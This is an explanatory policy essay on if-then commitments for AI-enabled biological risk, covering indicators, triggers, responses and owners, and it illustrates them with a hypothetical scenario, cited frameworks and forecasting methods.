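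Such an agreement is an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives its basic form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about the future can still agree on this, because those who think AI will soon be able to coach weapon-makers expect the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, while those who think this will never happen expect it to require little more than some testing.

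### Indicator, trigger, response and owner

A usable commitment has four parts. The indicator is the event or measurement that people watch, and the trigger is the value at which somebody must act. The response is the action required, and the owner is the person or organisation with the duty and the power to take it.

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) gives an example from 2023. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father in a remote Cambodian village and killed his daughter, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the President at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. They compared cases in nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and did not wake anyone. If the virus had been spreading, the government would have needed to commit billions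 of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Agreeing on the trigger in advance protected the team from both overreacting and missing a real emergency.

The same four parts fit the Alder scenario, in which a government worries about the untrained group whatever Alder decides. The scenario's law on suppliers' checks arrives in October 2028. Suppose that the government had instead adopted this rule at the start of 2027:

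| Part | The government's rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many more novices in every 100 finish a standard laboratory trial with an AI model than with the internet alone |
| Trigger | 15 or more, for any developer's model, with an unclear result counting unless the 95% range excludes 15 |
| Response | Suppliers' checks on customers become compulsory three months later, under regulations that lawyers have already drafted |
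| Owner | The health minister, who must sign the regulations within two weeks or explain to parliament why not |

In the two variants with a strong coach, a closed model passes the trial in July 2027. The minister signs, and the checks are in force by late October, before the rival publishes its open-weight model in November. When the group places its order in June 2028, the supplier asks it to identify itself.

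The rule works because the response is quick. If the lawyers had started drafting only after the trial result, and the law had taken a year, it would have come into force in July 2028, a month after the order. The time that a response takes therefore determines how early its trigger has to be:

latest useful trigger = date the response must be working − time the response takes

A fast group that downloads the rival's model in November 2027 and prepares for six months is ready in May 2028. If the government needs three months to respond, it can wait until February 2028 to act. If it needs twelve, it would have to act in May 2027, two months before any model has passed the trial. Drafting the regulations in advance saves nine months, and very little is lost if the trigger is never met.

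### What the experts in Paris wanted

Rules of this kind had strong support at a workshop that RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. About 25 experts from governments, companies and research institutions filled in questionnaires beforehand, then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and ways of working together. They preferred measurable indicators to broad hypothetical scenarios, and favoured "modular" frameworks that tie concrete triggers to responses chosen in advance. With a modular framework, officials can presumably replace one rule when the science changes without renegotiating the rest.

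Strategic scenario planning was still among the eight actions the participants proposed. That is sensible, because an indicator means little without a scenario behind it. For example, a yearly count of new biological tools is useful only if someone can explain how one more tool changes what an attacker can do. In the Alder example, the scenario shows that suppliers' checks are the thing to speed up.

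Assigning responsibility for each measure has had less attention. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later workshop, held in Washington in January 2026, where 22 participants worked in small teams on ways to reduce the risk. They drew up preliminary plans that set out who would be responsible for each measure, what it depended on and how it might fail. A written plan does not oblige an agency to accept a job, but it reveals when two agencies each assume that the other will do it.

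### RAND's rules for biological tools

Most existing commitments cover general-purpose models. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), which Allison Berke and five co-authors published at RAND in December, applies the if-then approach to specialised tools. Berke and colleagues argue that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that existing rules cannot respond to a hazardous new capability in near real time. Their framework identifies hazardous capabilities, considers the thresholds at which each becomes a serious risk and maps each capability to policy responses. Some responses are preparations that policymakers can make before a tool reaches the threshold.

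Rules tied to specific capabilities suit this field better than one rule for all "biological AI", since most tools raise little concern. The rules should also take account of access, because the right response to a capability depends on it. As a hypothetical example, if independent testers find that an unpublished tool has a high-risk design capability, the rule could be that its developer offers it only to vetted users. If the tool is already public, that response is useless, and the same finding should lead officials to tighten the screening of DNA orders instead.

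For biological tools, data collection is also an unusually early indicator. A model needs suitable training data, so when a laboratory starts to collect a large, sensitive dataset, officials can begin testing for the capability it would support. This may give them months or years of warning, although many such datasets will never lead to a dangerous tool.

### What European rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes risk scenarios in its safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. Signatories adopt a framework for keeping "systemic" risks acceptable, put it into practice and keep it up to date, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, in whatever number and detail is appropriate, and then build on these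 when they model the risk. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

This makes scenarios a routine part of a developer's work, but "appropriate" could mean two paragraphs or two hundred pages, and the Code allows a scenario with no date, named actor or measurable trigger. The chapter covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), so most of the specialised tools that concern Berke and colleagues fall outside it.

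The Code is voluntary. Its chairs describe it, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose obligations are binding. A developer that refuses to sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but may use other means to show that it does. From August 2026, the Act as passed in 2024 lets the Commission fine developers that fail in these duties. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer's scenarios therefore have legal weight as evidence that it met its obligations, even though no law prescribes their content.

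### Two American proposals

Panjabi wrote soon after President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord on superintelligence, a voluntary agreement, and complained that it left companies to decide when a risk was serious enough to act on. The accord calls for independent assessments. Outside assessors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but somebody still has to choose the triggers. Panjabi suggests three:

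| What to watch for | What Panjabi pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| A customer orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or an automated laboratory runs it | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers |

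These indicators are well chosen because each concerns the point where a person becomes able to act on knowledge from a model. But they are much looser triggers than the one Panjabi used for bird flu. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, who outscored experts on several sets of biology questions with a model's help, might already count as meeting the first. Most of the paired actions are also ways to detect that an indicator has been met, rather than responses to it. For example, tracing tools are needed to spot an AI-generated sequence in an order, but having them doesn't settle what a government should do when it finds one.

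SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* concentrates on making the observation. It argues that governments should build the means to assess biological capabilities before a sudden jump. Its example comes from cyber security. When Claude Mythos turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave defenders early access, which worked only because one company chose to do it. Two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave it 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic took the model offline worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. Officials feared that users could get round the safeguards, which was an indicator of sorts, but they had no agreed trigger or response.

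SecureBio expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology, where people disagree even about what counts as a dangerous capability. It wants independent evaluators to have proper access to models, and legal protection for developers who submit to testing and fix the problems it reveals. It also wants standard tests, so that scores are comparable across models, and a default of withholding advanced biological capabilities from unverified users. Scores on its own index, which combines several biology tests, have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next.

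SecureBio builds such tests, so it would benefit from a policy that required them. The argument is still sound, because a trigger is useless if nobody can measure the indicator in time. But a higher index score does not establish that a beginner has become more dangerous in a real laboratory, as the trial with 153 novices showed. SecureBio also leaves policymakers to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Until they do, a government could lose crucial time arguing over who should respond, even if it has excellent measurements.

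People already disagree in public about whether AI has crossed the important thresholds. Panjabi reports Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed several this year, including one for biological attack. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report, told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Gates and Guerra may not be contradicting each other, because they have no shared list of thresholds.

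### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Until a trigger for action is reached, people may want to know which scenario they are heading towards. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose attaching a cluster of forecasting questions to each scenario, because a scenario is too broad to forecast as a whole and a single forecast is too narrow to guide policy. Analysts look for events that would happen soon if a given scenario were unfolding, and ask good forecasters how likely those events are. For a scenario in which China comes to dominate the world by 2050, one suggested question was whether it would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020.

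Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI make biological weapons easier?" fails the test, while "Will any developer report, by 31 July 2027, a trial in which AI enables at least 15 more novices in every 100 to finish?" comes close to passing once the author has specified the trial.

The questions should also have different answers in different scenarios. Suppose that analysts give a 30% chance that a model able to coach beginners will exist by the end of 2027, and choose among three questions about what will happen by July. All the figures are invented:

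| Question | Chance of "yes" if the coach is coming | Chance of "yes" if it is not | The 30% becomes, after "yes" | The 30% becomes, after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer report a strong trial result? | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |
| Do testers find that most novices get a sound plan for the trial's DNA exercise from a model? | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% |
| Does a model set a new record on a written virology test? | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |

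The 84% comes from Bayes' rule, 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05). A new record on the written test should hardly change anyone's mind, because it would be likely either way, though it would probably get the most newspaper coverage. An analyst who hears "yes" to two of the questions can't apply the rule twice with these figures, because a model that gives sound plans is also more likely to do well in a trial.

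Intelligence agencies have used lists of warning signs since the early 1960s, when American analysts listed the actions that might precede an attack by the Soviet Union and China. Scoblic and Tetlock point out two problems with such lists. People who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere, and they are poor at judging which events will matter. Precise forecasting questions leave less room for wishful or fearful interpretation, and a varied set of them prevents one dramatic event from determining the whole assessment. Forecasts also change before the event, so officials get an earlier warning than the event itself would give.

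*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turns the proposal into a procedure for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Analysts break each scenario into drivers and observable signals, write questions about the signals, and keep those whose answers would be most useful for a decision. When a question resolves unexpectedly, they revise the scenario.

The method suits near-term scenarios because, as Scoblic and Tetlock concede, even the best forecasters do little better than chance three to five years ahead. In biological AI, they have sometimes done worse over much shorter periods, as with their forecasts for the virology test. A rising forecast is therefore a good reason to start preparations that require few resources, such as drafting regulations, but not enough on its own to justify a response that requires many.

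### When the trigger comes too late

The most serious weakness of a trigger is that proof may come only after the danger is out of control. A laboratory trial takes months to organise and run, and somebody may publish a comparable open-weight model before the results appear. Even a perfect measurement of a model's capability is no help if the developer has already released the weights.

Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present. His example is a model that would give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Alder's strong coach would fall short of that. If 25% of novices can finish the laboratory work and 26% of those get past the other obstacles, the chance is about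 6.5%. The board's trigger concerns only the laboratory work, so it comes earlier and already contains a buffer.

OpenAI went further when it treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence, because it could not rule the capability out. Whether this is wise depends on the costs. If *p* is the chance that the model has the capability, *L* is the harm that early safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards, then acting before proof is worthwhile when:

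*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that extra safeguards would cost $20 million in lost business and frustrated researchers, and would prevent $400 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous. The developer should add them once *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 5%. After the trial with mid-2025 models, there was still roughly a one-in-eight chance that AI more than doubles a novice's success on a typical task. If that were the relevant capability, a developer with these costs should have added the safeguards, even though most people found the result reassuring. The case for caution is stronger still for open weights, because a company cannot recall them once they have been downloaded, whereas it can relax a filter later.

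Companies are more willing to act early when the response costs them little. Extra filters annoy some customers, but halting a major release could cost billions, so OpenAI's caution at the lower threshold is weak evidence of what any company would do at the upper one. It is also hard to know when to end a precautionary response, since Karnofsky accepts that nobody will probably ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. If every new model counts as High because nobody can prove otherwise, the label no longer distinguishes models that help a little from those that help a lot. A precautionary response should have a review date and a result that would end it, such as a large trial in which novices gain almost nothing.

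### When the result is unclear

Waiting for better evidence does not guarantee a clear answer. A model that fails a test may pass it after a skilled user prompts it differently or connects it to more tools. A model may also pass because it memorised similar questions. A company that wants to release the model has an incentive to favour the interpretation that permits release.

The parties can settle much of this before they see the result. The government's rule for the Alder scenario states what happens if the trial is inconclusive, so nobody will need to debate that in the summer of 2027. Making sure the test measures the right thing is harder. Karnofsky suggests an experiment in which one group of novices can consult a human expert by online chat and another cannot. That would show which steps an expert helps with most, and evaluators could then check whether a model answers the same questions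 as well. It would also supply the missing comparison for any threshold that mentions "an experienced technician". If even an expert could barely help the novices by chat, the untrained group's scenario would need rethinking.

Some ambiguity will remain. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold, expressed as expected harm. They produced an illustrative one for cyber attacks but concluded that the evidence for biology is too limited to support any number. An owner may therefore have to act on a judgement, and the rule should name who makes it, preferably someone who does not profit from the release.

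### When companies move their own thresholds

Voluntary commitments are easy to change. Anthropic rewrote its upper biological threshold as its models approached it, and Anterola and colleagues describe another change in cyber security. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed sophisticated cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without setting a threshold, though Anthropic still runs the tests. The original commitments also varied between companies. Of the twelve companies' safety policies METR compared in 2025, nine had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

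Companies sometimes have good reason to revise their commitments. Karnofsky called the first ones prototypes and expected some to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Some developers also fear that keeping strict rules will let a rival with none take the lead. Karnofsky describes an "escape clause" for this, under which a company may drop its commitments if someone who does not follow them is close to building a more capable model. A company that includes the clause is being honest, but its commitments then depend on what the least careful developer does.

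The blog post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has now met or nearly met the triggers people would have written in 2020, and concludes that companies should pause development. But anyone who writes a trigger in hindsight can choose one that has already been met. A milder version would still be useful. When a company changes a threshold, it could publish what the old wording would have required of its current models, and keep the old safeguards until an outside body has reviewed the change. Readers could then tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

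A trigger eventually needs an owner other than the company it restrains. Karnofsky expects regulation to replace voluntary commitments, and Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, measured in a shared way, that any company could exceed. Their method doesn't yet give a number for biology, so a regulator could begin by requiring the same kind of trial from every developer and publishing the results.

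### The case nobody listed

After failing for years with biological weapons, Aum Shinrikyo killed people on the Tokyo subway with the chemical agent sarin. If police had set triggers only for the sect's biological work, its work on sarin would not have set them off. Any list of AI capabilities, including the six candidates in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), could similarly omit the one that leads to harm. A list can even increase the risk if officials treat whatever is missing from it as safe.

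Karnofsky answers that different threats often call for the same safeguards. Protecting a model's weights from theft helps whether the thief wants to make a virus, a nerve agent or something nobody has imagined. Disease surveillance also helps against a range of threats. Spending on both safeguards should not wait for any trigger.

A government can also write one deliberately vague rule for credible reports of AI-assisted misuse that no other rule covers. The rule would require a named official to convene a named group within a week, and the group would have to either act or publish its reasons for waiting. This doesn't guarantee any particular response, but it makes someone responsible for dealing with cases that the other rules didn't anticipate.

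Slow changes are harder to catch. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments fit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many smaller incidents. If AI gradually led thousands more hobbyists to handle dangerous materials carelessly, there might never be a particular day when anyone had to act. A yearly review could look for such trends. Reviewers could also try to write a plausible scenario that causes serious harm without setting off any existing trigger and, if they succeed, add a rule to cover it.
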